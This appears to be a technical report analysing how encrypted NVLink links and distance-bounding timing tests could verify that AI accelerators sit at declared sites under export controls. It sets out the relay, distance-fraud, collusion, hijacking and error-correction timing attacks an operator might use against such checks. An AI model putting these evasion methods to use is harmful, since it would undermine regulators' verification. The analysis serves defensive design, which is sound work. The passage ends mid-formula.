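In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid ran the same tests on four B200s with confidential computing on and off. Two of the tests are collective operations, in which all the GPUs exchange data at once. In an all-reduce, each GPU gets the sum of all the GPUs' numbers, and in an all-to-all, each GPU sends different data to each of the others. The last column of the table is recalculated from the measurements.

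| Test | Encryption off | Encryption on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12.0% |
| Write by copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −10.9% |
| Two-way write by copy engine | 18,471 GB/s | 16,411 GB/s | −11.2% |
| Read by compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18.1% |
| Write by compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18.3% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −15.7% |
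| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −12.8% |
| Delay of a small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

Asad and Grunseid give the loss for both collective operations as 10%, which does not match their measurements. The figures in the first five rows, such as 9,170 GB/s, are probably sums over the 12 possible sender–receiver pairs, because four B200s can send at most 4 × 900 = 3,600 GB/s at once. If so, each pair reached about 764 GB/s without encryption and 673 GB/s with it. The percentages are the same either way.

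The 11 to 18% bandwidth loss has a limited effect on most real work, because GPUs spend much of their time computing. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1.5% when four GPUs served a large mixture-of-experts model and about 3% when eight did. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%, which they attribute entirely to encrypted communication. An operator might accept the serving losses but resist the training loss.

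The loss also depends on how engineers divide the model. In one test, pairs of GPUs shared each attention layer (the part of the model that relates tokens to one another) and had to combine their results. The loss grew from 9.0% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for prompts of about 32,000. For a different model, whose attention layers needed no such exchange, the loss fell from 11.1% on the short prompts to 1.9% on the long ones.

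The added delay is a larger problem for link tests. An encrypted write took 14.5 microseconds. That is close to the 16 microseconds Ma and colleagues measured for an unencrypted network round trip, although they used older GPUs and a different test. Confidential mode also makes the GPU's standard event timers inaccurate. A test that uses timing to distinguish NVLink from a network would need to avoid the slow encrypted path or measure it very precisely.

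### From pairs to a closed group

Encrypted links could enforce the fixed set of chips that export-control proposals describe. A trusted body, such as the manufacturer, would sign a list of the chips in the set. At start-up, each chip would check the signature and confirm that it is on the list. It would then run a handshake with each of the others, reject any unlisted chip, and discard all traffic without a valid authentication tag. Each chip would also sign a report naming the list and the neighbours it had accepted, so that a remote verifier could compare the reports.

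This takes many keys but little memory. In a rack of 72 chips, each chip would share keys with 71 others. With a separate key for each direction, each chip would hold 142 keys, and there would be 5,112 different keys across the rack. At 32 bytes per key, each chip would have to store about 4.5 kilobytes.

A single key for the whole group would be simpler to distribute but riskier. AES-GCM is unsafe if two messages under the same key use the same 96-bit number. If all 72 chips started counting from zero, their first packets would all use the same number, so each chip would need its own range. Receivers also couldn't use a shared key to tell which member sent a packet, and an operator who extracted the key from one chip could read the whole group's traffic.

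Either version closes only the NVLink ports. A listed chip could still send data through its PCIe port to a network card, so the chips would also have to restrict that route.

### The forwarding argument

Suppose that the operator puts a relay between A and B. The relay has no keys. It receives each packet from one chip and sends an identical packet to the other. The handshake cannot detect it, for the following reasons:

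1. A decides whether to accept B by checking the bits that arrive at its port against its stored keys, its nonce and its message count.
2. The relay can deliver the same bits in the same order as a cable would, without knowing what they mean.
3. The same bits, checked in the same way, give the same result.

Therefore, if A accepts B over a direct cable, A also accepts B through the relay, whether B is in the same rack or in another country. Stronger algorithms and longer keys make no difference, because the relay works without breaking the cryptography.

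Unlike the third premise, which is a matter of logic, the second depends on engineering. Ordinary PCIe switches already forward encrypted packets. An NVLink relay would be harder to build because it would have to produce the link's proprietary electrical signals at both ends and answer each chip's routine acknowledgements on time. In PCIe, IDE leaves those acknowledgements unprotected, so a relay could generate them itself. It is unclear whether NVLink also leaves them unprotected. An operator might be able to adapt existing NVLink hardware, such as a GPU whose firmware it controls, instead of designing a relay from scratch.

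If the relay has to carry only the handshake, its speed hardly matters. The nonces in NVIDIA's sample run are 32 bytes, and the type of signature its GB200 switches use is 96 bytes. Even with the certificates, the exchange is a few kilobytes, which any office network could carry. A relay that must also support real work between the chips needs far more capacity, and a verifier can test for that capacity.

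Relaying would be harder if B answered only challenges that arrived through its NVLink port and included the port's number in its signed reply. The operator could then no longer deliver the challenge through B's PCIe port or driver and would need NVLink equipment at both ends. But the signed port number would not rule out a relay, because it would still be correct if a relay were plugged into that port. Adding B's location to the signed message would not help either, because B cannot independently determine where it is.

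That leaves the first premise. A could check something besides the bits, such as how quickly they arrive or the physical shape of the signal, and a relay might not be able to reproduce it.

An exporter who only wants to stop a closed group from growing could accept a relay between two listed chips, because the relay adds no outside member, but a regulator who wants evidence that the chips are at a declared site could not accept it.

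### The cuckoo attack

Bryan Parno described a closely related problem in 2008. Many computers contain a TPM, a security chip that can sign a report of the software the computer has started. A user who suspects malicious software might ask the TPM for this report. The malicious software can intercept the request and forward it to the attacker's own computer, which has a genuine TPM and clean software. The user then receives a valid report about the wrong machine. Parno called this the cuckoo attack.

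The attack works because a manufacturer's certificate shows that a key belongs to some genuine TPM, but not that this TPM is inside the computer on the user's desk. The user needs to learn the right key in a way that the malicious software can't alter, for example from a code printed on the computer's case.

Accelerators are open to the same substitution. In a version of it, Chuang and colleagues passed off a GPU attestation from another computer as their own. If the verifier accepts any certificate from NVIDIA, the operator can have any genuine GPU it can reach answer in place of a missing B. A list of expected chips, like the one for a fixed set, prevents this by requiring an answer from B itself.

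Even with the list, the operator can forward the challenge to the real B elsewhere. Parno's user could compare the key with a code on the computer's case because the computer was in the same room, but a remote verifier has only the operator's word for which chip is in which rack. Nertney and Gilson say that one challenge they have met in NVIDIA's attestation work is binding separate components into one trusted system to prevent "relay and substitution attacks".

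## How can response time bound the distance between two chips?

Distance bounding relies on the fact that a relay can copy every bit of a handshake but can't deliver the bits instantly. One device sends an unpredictable challenge, times the answer, and calculates the greatest distance from which that answer could have come.

Suppose accelerator A sends a challenge and receives B's answer after a round-trip time T. Part of T is B's turnaround time, t, which B takes between receiving the challenge and sending its answer. The signals spend the rest of the time travelling. If they travel at speed v, the distance between A and B is at most

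d = v × (T − t) / 2

*Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) uses this formula with v equal to the speed of light, about 30 cm per nanosecond, so each nanosecond of round trip allows 15 cm of distance. Signals in a cable travel at roughly two-thirds of that speed, so a metre of cable adds about 10 nanoseconds to the round trip. Signals on a circuit board can be slower still. *Keep Your Enemies Close* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007) reports a delay of 2.16 nanoseconds along a 30 cm line, which means the signal travelled at less than half the speed of light.

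A cautious verifier should still use the speed of light in the formula, because a relay could use radio instead of the genuine link's type of cable, and radio waves travel through air at nearly the speed of light.

The result is only an upper limit on the distance, because B can seem farther away by waiting before it answers. B can seem closer only by answering before the challenge arrives or by answering faster than the turnaround time A subtracts. An unpredictable challenge prevents early answers, apart from lucky guesses, and a very short turnaround time limits how much closer B can seem by answering faster.

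### Why a signature takes too long

The simplest test would be to send a nonce and time the signed reply. *simTPM* (Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel, 2019) explored this for phones, using a development board as the test device. The design puts the functions of a TPM security chip into a SIM card, which is removable, so the card has to check that the start-up code reporting to it is running on the same phone. To do this, the card would time the signed reply to a 64-bit nonce it sends.

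The connection between the card and the processor has a delay of only 35 to 72 nanoseconds, but in 30 trials the signed reply took between 563 and 894 microseconds, almost all of it spent computing the signature. Chakraborty and colleagues considered a threshold of 721 microseconds, which 83% of the genuine replies met. If a distant processor signs in 563 microseconds, a relay has 158 microseconds to spare, enough for light to travel almost 24 km and back. They concluded that attacks on the test were feasible.

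According to a doctoral thesis by Puddu, Parno considered distance bounding as a defence against the cuckoo attack but decided that TPMs sign too slowly for it. De Oliveira Nunes, Ding and Tsudik (2020), in *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem*, note that newer security hardware is faster, but that its signing time still varies too much for protocols that tolerate errors of only a few nanoseconds. Distance-bounding protocols therefore do the slow cryptography before or after the timed exchange.

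### The Brands–Chaum protocol

Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, introduced the first protocol built this way. Capkun, El Defrawy and Tsudik (2010), in *GDB*, describe its general form. With A as the verifier and B as the prover, it works as follows:

1. A generates n random challenge bits, and B generates n random secret bits.
2. B sends A a commitment, a value that fixes B's bits without revealing them.
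3. A sends its first challenge bit. B immediately returns the XOR of that bit and its own first bit, which is 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. A records the round-trip time.
4. They repeat this for each remaining bit.
5. B reveals its secret bits and signs the challenges and answers.
6. A checks the commitment, the signature, every answer and every time.

Suppose the operator has a relay beside A, while the real B is far away. The relay has to answer each challenge before B could have received it. It can guess, with a 1/2 chance of being right.

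The relay can also guess A's challenge and send it to B in advance. B's answer reveals B's secret bit, which lets the relay answer A's real challenge correctly. But B will later sign the guessed challenge, and the signature will match A's record only if the guess was right. The relay again has a 1/2 chance of guessing right in each round, so its chance over 32 rounds is (1/2)^32, or about one in 4.3 billion.

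Two accelerators may need to test each other, in case the operator has stolen one chip's key. Capkun and colleagues describe a version of the test in which each answer also serves as a challenge in the other direction. Chip A sends a challenge bit, chip B returns it combined with a secret bit of its own, and A combines B's reply with A's next challenge bit. Testing both directions over 32 rounds takes 65 timed messages instead of 128.

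### The Hancke–Kuhn protocol

Hancke and Kuhn, in *An RFID distance bounding protocol*, designed a protocol for simple radio tags, such as those in door cards. It moves all the cryptography before the timed exchange. Jangid, Engelmann and Lin (2026), in *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols*, summarise the steps:

1. A and B, which already share a secret key, exchange nonces.
2. Both feed the key and the nonces into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. They get 2n bits and split them into two rows of n.
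3. A sends a challenge bit. If it is 0, B returns the next bit from the first row. If it is 1, B returns the next bit from the second row. A records the round-trip time.
4. After n rounds, A compares the answers with its own copy of the rows and checks the times.

This protocol has no final signature to expose a relay that sent B guessed challenges in advance. The relay guesses each challenge correctly half the time, and then it has the right answer. Otherwise, it has a bit from the wrong row, which still matches the right answer half the time. Its chance of answering a round correctly is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and its chance of passing all 32 rounds is about one in 10,000. A would need 78 rounds to match the security of 32 Brands–Chaum rounds.

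B's nonce is necessary because the rows would otherwise depend only on A's nonce. The relay could then run the protocol with B twice, sending only zeros the first time and only ones the second, to learn both rows.

The protocol trades some security per round for tolerance of transmission errors. A can accept a few wrong bits, whereas a signature over a garbled challenge fails. But this tolerance also helps the relay. If A accepts one wrong answer in 32, the relay's chance of success rises from about one in 10,000 to one in 850.

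### Adapting the protocol to a fast link

Designers of radio protocols use one-bit challenges because a long message gives a relay extra time. If the unpredictable part comes early in the message, the relay can forward it while the rest is still arriving. Drimer and Murdoch calculated that, with an ordinary payment card, an attacker could gain 27 milliseconds by moving a nonce from the end of a roughly 30-byte command to the beginning. That is enough time for a relay over thousands of kilometres.

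Long challenges are much less risky on a fast link. A 64-byte packet contains 512 bits and takes 2.56 nanoseconds to send on a 200 Gbit/s lane. Even if a relay saved all of that time, it could hide only 38 cm of the distance between the chips.

Long challenges also make a relay very unlikely to guess every answer. Suppose half the packet carries challenge bits and the port looks up all 256 answers at once, using Hancke and Kuhn's two rows. The relay's chance of getting every bit right in a single round is (3/4)^256, or about 10^−32. Further rounds then mainly help reduce timing errors.

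A test over NVLink could work like this:

1. A and B run a handshake over the link and derive a fresh key for the test.
2. Each chip computes the two rows of answers and stores them in circuits beside its NVLink port.
3. A's port sends a challenge packet and records the time.
4. B's port selects the answers and returns them at once.
5. A's port records when the answers arrive.
6. After many rounds, each with fresh rows, both chips sign a report of the exchange for the remote verifier.

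The response has to come from circuits beside the port because every other part of the chip adds a delay that can vary. Ma and colleagues cite measurements in which a network round trip took 24.3, 18.0 or 16.7 microseconds, depending on how the system started the transfer. The 7.6-microsecond difference between the slowest and fastest equals the round-trip delay of 760 metres of cable.

An NVLink port can answer while the other side is still sending, because NVLink has a separate sublink for each direction. Drimer and Murdoch's smartcard design uses one data wire for both directions, so the two ends have to take turns. They noted that separate wires would make the design easier.

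De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that ordinary devices lack the required special radios and precise clocks, securely wired to the root of trust. On an accelerator, the NVLink port could replace the radio. The manufacturer would still have to add the answer circuits and a precise timer, and ensure that the root of trust signs their real output. An operator could not add these to existing chips by updating ordinary software.

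A can safely subtract the turnaround time that engineers measured on genuine chips only if the operator has not modified B to answer faster. Otherwise, B will seem closer than it is, which is called distance fraud. Ranganathan and colleagues list radio designs with turnaround times of about 100, 40, 3 and 1 nanoseconds. A modified device that answered instantly could seem 15 metres closer in the slowest design but only 15 cm closer in the fastest. The fastest design reflects the challenge without interpreting it, but a port that must decode packets cannot do this.

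### The delay budget of a chip link

Hancke (2010) warns that ordinary radio-tag channels are unsuitable for distance bounding because their error correction and packet markers add delays that an attacker can exploit. Fast chip links have similar but much shorter delays. The table gives estimates of these delays for one direction of a 200 Gbit/s lane, using block sizes from fast Ethernet. NVLink is proprietary and may use different block sizes.

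| Source of delay | Minimum time | How much it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a 64-byte packet | 2.6 ns | Hardly at all |
| Collecting a 66-bit coding block | 0.3 ns | By up to 0.3 ns |
| Collecting a 5,440-bit error-correction block | 27 ns | By up to 27 ns |
| Moving data between two clocks | 1 ns per tick at 1 GHz | By a few ticks |
| Waiting behind other traffic | None on an idle link | Without a fixed limit |
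| One metre of cable | 5 ns | Hardly at all |

The encoder groups bits into short blocks so that the receiver can find their boundaries and keep its timing. This adds very little delay at 200 Gbit/s.

Error correction adds more delay because the receiver normally waits for a whole block before correcting it. This delays a challenge by up to 27 nanoseconds if it is at the start of the block, and by almost nothing if it is at the end. If neither chip controls where its message falls in a block, the round trip can vary by up to 54 nanoseconds. Placing each challenge and answer at a fixed position in its block would remove this variation. Other designs have shorter waits, such as PCIe 6, which corrects errors in 256-byte units that take 2 nanoseconds to arrive over 16 lanes. Decoding also adds some time in every design.

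Buffers add a smaller but less predictable delay. The two chips' clocks run at slightly different rates, so each receiver has a small buffer that absorbs the difference. The time data spends there changes as the buffer fills and empties. Other traffic on the link creates longer queues, and an uncorrectable error can make the sender retransmit a packet. A could avoid most of these delays by pausing other traffic and discarding any round that needed a retransmission.

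Fixed delays do little harm if both chips are honest, because engineers can measure them on genuine hardware and include them in the turnaround time. Variable delays are a bigger problem, but most only make a round slower than its minimum, so A could run 1,000 rounds and use the shortest. If a relay adds at least 50 nanoseconds to every round, the shortest round will also be at least 50 nanoseconds longer. Using the shortest round doesn't remove the differences between individual chips or the error in the original calibration.

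An NVLink switch makes the test harder because its internal delay also varies with traffic. GPU A could treat the switch as part of the path and allow for that delay, or each GPU could test its own distance to the switch. The second option would require the switch to have its own answer circuits and a trusted key. Even if both distances were short, the switch might still forward packets in ways that were not declared.

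Testing every pair of GPUs in a 72-GPU rack would take only about half a second, not counting the handshakes, even if the 2,556 pairs took turns and each ran 1,000 rounds of 200 nanoseconds. Capkun and colleagues show that a device on a radio channel can estimate its own distance by overhearing another pair's test. GPUs on separate wires cannot overhear each other, so each pair needs its own test.

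### How much cable an uncertainty can hide

Jangid and colleagues give the usual formula, in which the longest acceptable round trip is the time light takes to cover twice the greatest permitted distance, plus the longest turnaround time. For a known cable, A can use the cable's delay in place of the light travel time.

Suppose a genuine link has 2 metres of cable, and B's turnaround time varies between 150 and 160 nanoseconds. The cable adds 20 nanoseconds, so genuine round trips take between 170 and 180 nanoseconds. A sets the limit at 180 nanoseconds to accept all of them.

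If B is now farther away and answers in its fastest time, 150 nanoseconds, the signals have 30 nanoseconds to travel. That is enough for 3 metres of cable, or 4.5 metres at the speed of light. The 10-nanosecond variation in B's turnaround time hides an extra metre of cable, and an uncertainty of 100 nanoseconds would hide 10 metres.

Software timing is much less precise. A small unencrypted write on B200 GPUs took 3.7 microseconds. An uncertainty that large would leave the distance uncertain by 370 metres of cable, or by 555 metres if the signal travelled at the speed of light. The actual uncertainty might be smaller, since engineers could measure the normal software delay and subtract it.

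The table shows how much extra distance could go undetected with different timing uncertainties, and which relays a test could exclude. It assumes that the chips are honest and that a relay cannot save time elsewhere.

| Uncertainty in round trip | Extra cable hidden | Extra distance at light speed | Relays excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ns | 10 cm | 15 cm | Almost any added device |
| 10 ns | 1 m | 1.5 m | A relay that decodes 5,440-bit blocks |
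| 100 ns | 10 m | 15 m | Two such relays, one beside each chip |
| 1 µs | 100 m | 150 m | A path through ordinary network cards |
| 3.7 µs | 370 m | 555 m | A chip a kilometre away |
| 100 µs | 10 km | 15 km | A chip in a distant city |

The entries for decoding relays are based on the 27 nanoseconds each block takes. A relay that waits for a full block in each direction adds at least 54 nanoseconds to the round trip, so a test with an uncertainty of 100 nanoseconds could miss it. Two of these relays add at least 109 nanoseconds. A simpler device that copies the bits without correcting errors doesn't wait for a full block, so detecting it could require a precision of a few nanoseconds.

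At that precision, the verifier would also need to know the length of every genuine cable and the delay of every declared repeater. Otherwise, a repeater that the operator installed for good reasons could lead the verifier to reject a genuine link.

The precision a verifier needs depends on the claim being checked. A regulator who wants to know whether a chip is at the declared data centre could accept an uncertainty of a microsecond or more. Detecting a relay in the next rack requires an uncertainty of tens of nanoseconds or less, which calls for timing circuits in the port.

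### Tests on other wired devices

The closest precedent for a test between chips is Drimer and Murdoch's defence against relay attacks on payment cards. They had shown that a thief could relay a card's messages from a restaurant to a jeweller's shop, even with an added three-second delay. Their defence adapts the Hancke–Kuhn protocol to the wires between a card and a payment terminal.

Drimer and Murdoch implemented both ends on one programmable chip and connected them through external wires of 0.3, 1 and 2 metres. The terminal's side ran at 200 MHz, so each clock tick lasted 5 nanoseconds. With the 0.3-metre wire, the terminal read the answer correctly 20 nanoseconds after the timed step began, but 15 nanoseconds was too early. They estimated that an attacker using every trick they considered, with signals travelling at the speed of light, would have to be within about 6 metres.

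The design needed very little hardware, and over 64 rounds, a relay had roughly a one in 100 million chance of guessing every answer. But both ends were on the same chip, and the protocol exchanged single bits without the error-correction blocks of a modern serial link. The experiment shows that wired distance bounding can work within a few metres, but not that an NVLink port would achieve the same precision.

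*ProximiTEE* (Dhar, Puddu and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for Intel SGX, which runs programs in protected areas called enclaves. A small trusted device plugs into a server's USB port and sends the enclave an encrypted random number. The enclave adds one and returns the result, encrypted. Puddu's thesis reports an average round trip of 185 microseconds for a local enclave and 264 microseconds for a simulated relay to another computer over a one-metre Ethernet cable.

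The test accepts an enclave if at least 30% of 50 answers arrive within 186 microseconds. Puddu calculated that a genuine enclave passes with probability 0.999999977 and the simulated relay with probability 3.55 × 10^−34. The device then keeps sending challenges and closes the connection if the delays show that someone has moved it to another machine. Accelerators could repeat their timing tests in the same way, so an operator could not pass once and then rewire the cluster.

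Puddu's very low probability of a successful relay assumes that the attacker has no physical access to the server. Such an attacker must use the server's existing network card, and most of the added delay comes from network equipment, not from the one-metre cable. A data-centre operator could build a faster relay and connect it directly. Some genuine answers took only about 145 microseconds, 41 microseconds below the threshold, which would be enough time for a relay that added only cable delay to cover about 4 km.

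Video equipment uses a much looser test. In version 2.2 of High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), the copy protection on HDMI cables, the player sends the screen a random number and waits for a value that the screen computes from that number and a shared secret. The player rejects the screen if the value takes more than 20 milliseconds to arrive. Light can travel 3,000 km and back in that time, so this "locality check" can stop only very slow relays.

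The table compares the four tests. All distances assume that signals travel at the speed of light. The distance for Drimer and Murdoch is their own estimate.

| Test | Work during the timed step | Time available to a relay | Distance allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartcard design by Drimer and Murdoch | Select a stored bit | Tens of nanoseconds | About 6 m |
| ProximiTEE, by Dhar and colleagues | Decrypt, add one and encrypt | 41 µs in the fastest rounds | About 6 km |
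| simTPM, by Chakraborty and colleagues | Sign a nonce | 158 µs in the fastest rounds | About 24 km |
| HDCP 2.2 over HDMI | Compute a keyed hash | Up to 20 ms | Up to 3,000 km |

The physical connections in these systems are all short. Most of the difference comes from how much work the prover does during the timed step and how much spare time the designers allow.

### PCIe Precision Time Measurement

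Some computers already have hardware for measuring delays between chips. PCIe includes an optional feature called Precision Time Measurement (PTM), which synchronises the clocks of connected devices. One port sends a request at time t1, and the port at the other end receives it at t2. The second port replies at t3, and the first receives the reply at t4. The one-way delay is

((t4 − t1) − (t3 − t2)) / 2

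This is the distance formula without the signal speed, and t3 − t2 is the turnaround time. PTM expresses time in nanoseconds, although a device's own clock may be coarser. Because the ports themselves record the times, PTM avoids most of the software delays that affect an ordinary program.

PTM alone would not stop a cheating operator, because its designers assumed the devices would cooperate. The request contains no unpredictable challenge, so a relay beside A could answer without contacting B. The second port also reports its own turnaround time, and a relay could inflate that figure to hide its extra delay. Encryption could protect the reported figure from outsiders, but A would still need to send an unpredictable challenge that only B could answer.

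Precision Time Measurement (PTM) measures the PCIe connection, not the NVLink one. A manufacturer could put similar timestamp circuits in the NVLink port and add challenges, stored answers and signed reports. Engineers could use an existing PTM feature to help calibrate those circuits, but not as the link test itself.

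## How can a timing test be cheated?

An operator can cheat a timing test by having the wrong device answer it or by distorting the time that the testing chip measures. Researchers have found both kinds of attack on radio systems such as car keys and payment cards, and most of these attacks have an equivalent for two accelerators.

When accelerator A tests accelerator B, the operator's options for cheating depend on whether both chips are honest, only A is, or neither is. An honest chip has genuine firmware and keys that nobody else holds. If neither chip is honest, the operator can invent the whole exchange.

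### Relay fraud

*Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (Trujillo-Rasua, Martin and Avoine, 2014) traces relay fraud to a puzzle that Conway introduced in 1976. A girl plays chess by post against two grandmasters and passes each one's moves to the other. She is sure to win one game or draw both without choosing a move herself. In 1987, Desmedt, Bengio and Goutier proposed using the same trick against a protocol for proving identity. Car thieves now use it on keyless cars by relaying the signal of a key that is out of range.

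The operator can put one end of a relay beside accelerator A and the other beside accelerator B, which may be in another building. Both chips can follow the protocol correctly, and the operator needs no stolen key or altered firmware, so it would probably try this attack early.

Distance bounding defends against relays, but it can miss one whose delay is smaller than the timing uncertainty, such as a fast relay to the next rack.

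### Distance fraud

In distance fraud, B cheats alone to seem closer than it is. A radio tag can do this by sending its answer before the challenge arrives, which Trujillo-Rasua and colleagues call the early-reply strategy. In the Brands–Chaum protocol, each early answer has a 1/2 chance of being right. In the Hancke–Kuhn protocol, B knows both rows of answers, which agree in about half of the positions. B can safely answer early in those positions and has to guess in the rest, so its chance is 3/4 per bit, the same as a relay's. The chance of getting every bit right in a packet with 256 challenge bits is negligible.

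Answering quickly is a more promising way to cheat than answering early. To calculate its distance from B, A subtracts the turnaround time that engineers measured on genuine chips. Suppose this is 150 nanoseconds, and an operator who holds B's key builds a circuit that answers in 10 nanoseconds. The circuit can then be 14 metres of cable farther away than A calculates, or 21 metres if the signal travels at the speed of light.

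The operator might also speed up a genuine B. *An optimal distance bounding protocol based on pre-computation* warns that an attacker could overclock a radio tag that takes too long to answer. Running an accelerator's answer circuits 10% fast would shorten 150 nanoseconds to 136, enough to hide 1.4 metres of cable. This would work even if B were honest, but only if its answer circuits ran on a different clock from the link, because a link running 10% fast would stop working.

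The defence is to keep the turnaround time short, though it can't be shorter than the time a genuine port needs to decode a packet. The operator can't gain more than the whole turnaround time, so distance fraud moves the bound by metres or tens of metres. That is too little to matter if the verifier only wants to know which site a chip is at.

### Collusion fraud

In collusion fraud, a distant B has an accomplice beside A. Before the timed rounds, B computes its two rows of answers and sends them to the accomplice, which then answers A's challenges on time. B signs any final report itself, so its long-term key never has to leave B. The accomplice could be a circuit board with an NVLink port. The attack works even if A is honest, but it requires a dishonest B because genuine firmware would not send the rows to another device.

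The usual defence in radio protocols ties the answers to the key. For example, if the second row is the first row XORed with B's key, anyone who has both rows can calculate the key. *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) points out that all defences against terrorist fraud, the best-known form of this attack, assume that the cheat is unwilling to reveal its key. The accomplice could later use the key to impersonate the cheat, or the key could become evidence against the cheat.

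That assumption is reasonable for two thieves who don't trust each other, but it fails in a data centre, where one operator owns both B and the accomplice. The defence could even do harm there, because an operator who read both rows once would have the key permanently.

A chip manufacturer could do better by having the root of trust compute the rows in hardware and pass them straight to the circuits beside the port, where no firmware could read them. Altering the firmware would then not be enough to cheat, and the operator would have to open the chip or extract its key. The protocol can't stop an operator who has the key because, as Cremers and colleagues note, a verifier cannot distinguish two devices that hold the same key.

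### Distance hijacking

Cremers and colleagues added a fourth class, distance hijacking, in which a distant cheat passes off the quick answers of an honest device nearby as its own. In their example, a thief with a stolen smartcard sits in a van outside a secure building. An employee inside runs the Brands–Chaum protocol with the building's computer. The thief lets the timed answers through, blocks the employee's final signature, and signs the same exchange with the stolen card. The computer accepts the thief as being in the building because nothing before the signature linked the answers to a particular person.

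*Automatic analysis of distance bounding protocols* (Malladi, Bruhadeshwar and Kothapalli, 2010) had already reported this pattern in a simpler protocol. Its software analysis found that an attacker farther away than the honest device could use that device's timed answers and add its own authentication.

In a rack, the honest device would be a third accelerator, C, connected to A. Suppose that B is at a secret site and the operator wants A to report that B is in C's place. A relay on the cable between A and C passes on C's timed answers but replaces C's signature with B's. The relay can discard the genuine signature, whereas a radio attacker has to jam it. B must sign an exchange that it took no part in, but neither its key nor its rows have to leave the chip, so hardware that protects them doesn't prevent this attack.

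Cremers and colleagues found hijacking attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined. The protocols closest to Brands–Chaum tended to be vulnerable. Those derived from Hancke–Kuhn resisted the attacks because their timed answers depend on a key that the tester shares with the named device. A link test that uses Hancke–Kuhn rows should resist them for the same reason.

A Brands–Chaum design needs a repair, such as including B's identity in the commitment that B sends before the timed rounds. Two simpler repairs fail:

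- B could XOR its identity number into its answers. If B's and C's numbers differ in only k bits, however, the operator can guess those bits with probability (1/2)^k and overwrite them. Chips from one batch might have very similar serial numbers.
- The chips could encrypt everything except the timed answers. But B can pose as a tester, ask C to prove its distance, and pass C's commitment on to A as its own. Accelerators that test each other are particularly exposed, because every chip is entitled to act as a tester.

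Even a repaired protocol can become vulnerable if the same chips run another timing protocol whose answers also work in the first. A manufacturer that put timing tests on both NVLink and PCIe would need to ensure that answers from one test could not be used to pass the other.

### Gaining time below the protocol

A bit takes time to arrive, but all of these protocols treat its arrival as instantaneous. *So Near and Yet So Far* (Clulow, Hancke and colleagues, 2006) showed how an attacker can use that time.

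A receiver normally collects a signal's energy over a whole symbol, the shortest unit of transmission, before deciding what the symbol means. An attacker who receives a signal m times as clear as a receiver needs can decide after 1/m of the symbol. When sending, the attacker can stay silent for most of the symbol and then transmit at m times the normal amplitude during the last 1/m. The receiver adds up the energy and gets the usual result. An attacker can gain at most twice the duration of a symbol this way, according to *A Novel Demodulation Scheme for Secure and Reliable UWB Distance Bounding* (Rezaee, Singelee and Preneel, 2020).

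The gain was very large for some radios. Clulow and colleagues gave the example of the MICA2, a wireless sensor on which one bit lasted about 26 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 7.8 km. But on a 200 Gbit/s lane that sends two bits per symbol, a symbol lasts 10 picoseconds, so the attacker gains at most 3 millimetres.

Error correction gives the operator much more time to exploit. B can't use a challenge until it has received the whole 5,440-bit block containing it, which takes 27 nanoseconds. If A puts its challenge at the start of a block, a relay can read the challenge as it arrives, with an occasional uncorrected error, and insert it near the end of a block that it is already sending to B. The error-correction code involves no secret, so the relay can calculate valid check bits. B then receives the challenge up to 25 nanoseconds sooner than if the relay had copied the block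 unchanged.

Doing the same to B's answer brings the total gain to about 49 nanoseconds, enough to hide 4.9 metres of cable. A manufacturer can prevent this by placing every challenge and answer at the end of its block, where there is no waiting time to save.

The operator can also replace a slow path with a faster one. Clulow and colleagues describe this attack on systems that measure distance with sound, where a radio relay can carry the message almost a million times as fast. The attack gains much less against a cable, because signals in it already travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. An operator who replaced a 2-metre cable with a radio or laser link could place the accelerators 3 metres apart without increasing the signal's travel time.

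An operator could save more time by secretly removing declared equipment. Ma and colleagues measured round trips that took 0.4 microseconds longer with an NVLink switch than without one. If the switch caused the whole difference, removing it would let the operator add another 40 metres of cable without lengthening the round trip. A verifier could guard against this by having A also test its distance to the switch.

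The table compares the gains for the link described above. The distances assume that the extra signal travels at the speed of light.

| Method | Time gained per round trip | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Sending at the fastest rate the receiver tolerates | Under 0.1 ps | Under 0.02 mm |
| Guessing one bit of a long answer | 10 ps | 1.5 mm |
| Reading symbols early and sending them late | Up to 20 ps | 3 mm |
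| Moving messages within error-correction blocks | Up to 49 ns | 7.4 m |
| Answering in 10 ns instead of 150 ns | 140 ns | 21 m |
| Removing a declared switch | Up to about 400 ns | 60 m |

Clulow and colleagues recommend that designers use a medium in which signals travel at nearly the speed of light, send single bits without error correction, keep symbols short, and tolerate wrong bits. A fast chip link has extremely short symbols but does not meet the first two recommendations. Most of the operator's opportunities to cheat are therefore in the processing around the bits, which the manufacturer can change.

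### Attacks on ultra-wideband ranging

Ultra-wideband radio provides the best measured evidence of how such systems fail in practice. It uses pulses of about 2 nanoseconds, can measure distances to within 10 cm, and is built into many phones and car keys. *Ghost Peak* (Leu, Camurati and colleagues, 2021) reported the first over-the-air attack on the version with closely spaced pulses. The attack made Apple's U1 chips, which are in iPhones and AirTags, measure distances as shorter than they were. It also worked when a U1 was communicating with a chip from NXP or Qorvo.

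According to *Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun, 2023), the Ghost Peak attacker can't choose the false distance and succeeds only some of the time. The paper's own attack, Mix-Down, lets the attacker control the false distance. It exploits a mode in which one device sends a message, the other waits for an agreed time before replying, and the first subtracts that wait from the total time. The two devices' clocks never run at exactly the same speed, so the first device estimates the difference from the reply's radio frequency and corrects for it.

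The attacker retransmits the reply at a slightly lower frequency. The first device concludes that the other's clock is slow and that it must have waited too long. It subtracts the supposed excess, and the distance shrinks. The error in the one-way travel time is

wait × false clock difference / 2

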